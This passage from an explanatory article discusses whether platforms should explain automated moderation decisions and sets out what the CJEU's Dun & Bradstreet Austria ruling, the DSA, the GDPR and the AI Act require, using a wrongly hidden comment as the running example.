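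This is a strong argument for secrecy about spam filters, because a spammer can apply one successful edit to thousands of messages. It is weaker for the neighbour comment. An abuser gains little from learning that "straight" would have got the comment published, and nothing once the operator fixes the bug. But a platform can't automatically limit explanations to mistaken decisions, because if it could detect the mistakes automatically, it would already have corrected them.

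Secrecy also has limited value against a determined opponent. Anyone who can post comments and see which ones disappear already has black-box access, though it is slow. A spammer with many accounts can make hundreds of attempts, while an ordinary user will probably give up after two or three. Withholding explanations may therefore keep more information from people with a legitimate complaint than from professional evaders.

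Platforms could limit how many explanations each account receives, or provide an explanation after a human reviewer has upheld a complaint. They could also give full explanations to auditors and regulators in confidence. EU courts already use a similar arrangement for trade secrets.

### What the EU's highest court requires

In the case behind the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her unable to pay. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight, but the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good and didn't explain the assessment.

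The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so that the person can challenge the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough.

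The ruling also supports counterfactual explanations. For profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. An applicant might learn, for example, that the company would have approved her if she had lived at her address for longer. But the judges didn't require this kind of explanation.

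If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved.

The requirement to explain what the company "actually applied" makes faithfulness a legal matter as well as a technical one. A plausible account of equal weights doesn't meet this requirement if the real assessment worked differently. But the ruling gives no method for testing an explanation of a neural network, and an explanation based on a single edited input can mislead even when it is accurate.

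### Which laws cover a hidden comment

The GDPR right applies to a moderation decision only if the decision is fully automated and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Closing an account that somebody needs for work might meet that standard, but hiding one complaint about loud music probably doesn't. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

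The DSA applies more directly. Article 17 requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content because it is illegal or breaks their rules. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or rule that the content broke, and how to appeal. It must also disclose whether automation was used to find the content or make the decision. Deceptive bulk advertising, which includes much spam, is exempt.

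The statement doesn't have to include word scores or a counterfactual. Platforms above a certain size also submit their statements to the Commission's public database. They fill in most of an entry from fixed lists, such as the type of restriction, the category of content, and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. Other fields hold a written account of the facts and the rule, but platforms can use standard wording there. There is no field for the words that influenced the classifier. The author of the neighbour comment could therefore receive a statement saying that the platform had automatically detected and removed hate speech, and still not know that "gay" was the cause.

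Someone whose comment was wrongly hidden can appeal, and most platforms are not allowed to decide the appeal by automated means alone. A human reviewer will probably restore the comment. This corrects one decision, but the filter will keep hiding similar comments unless the platform looks for a pattern in its successful appeals.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, when a decision that relies on one has legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The list includes systems that screen job applications, so it can cover a text classifier that sorts résumés, but it doesn't include ordinary comment moderation.

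It is unclear when this right takes effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Article 86 isn't in the postponed chapter, so one could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, so people may not be able to rely on it until December 2027.

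| Law | Does it cover a hidden comment? | What the author can learn |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Yes, with exceptions such as bulk deceptive advertising | The alleged violation, the use of automation and how to appeal |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Only if the decision is fully automated and has a serious effect | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not in ordinary moderation | Nothing in this case |

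None of these three rights obliges a platform to repair its classifier. The DSA comes closer in its rules for the largest platforms. They must assess serious risks to fundamental rights, including risks from their moderation systems, and take reasonable measures against them. The measures listed in the DSA include testing and adapting algorithms.

The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act also removed a possible obstacle to finding bias. To check whether a filter treats gay users' comments unfairly, a platform may need to know which users are gay, and EU law tightly restricts the use of such data. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that providers and users of any AI system may now process this data, under safeguards, where strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. Under the amendment, this permission doesn't create an obligation to look for those biases.
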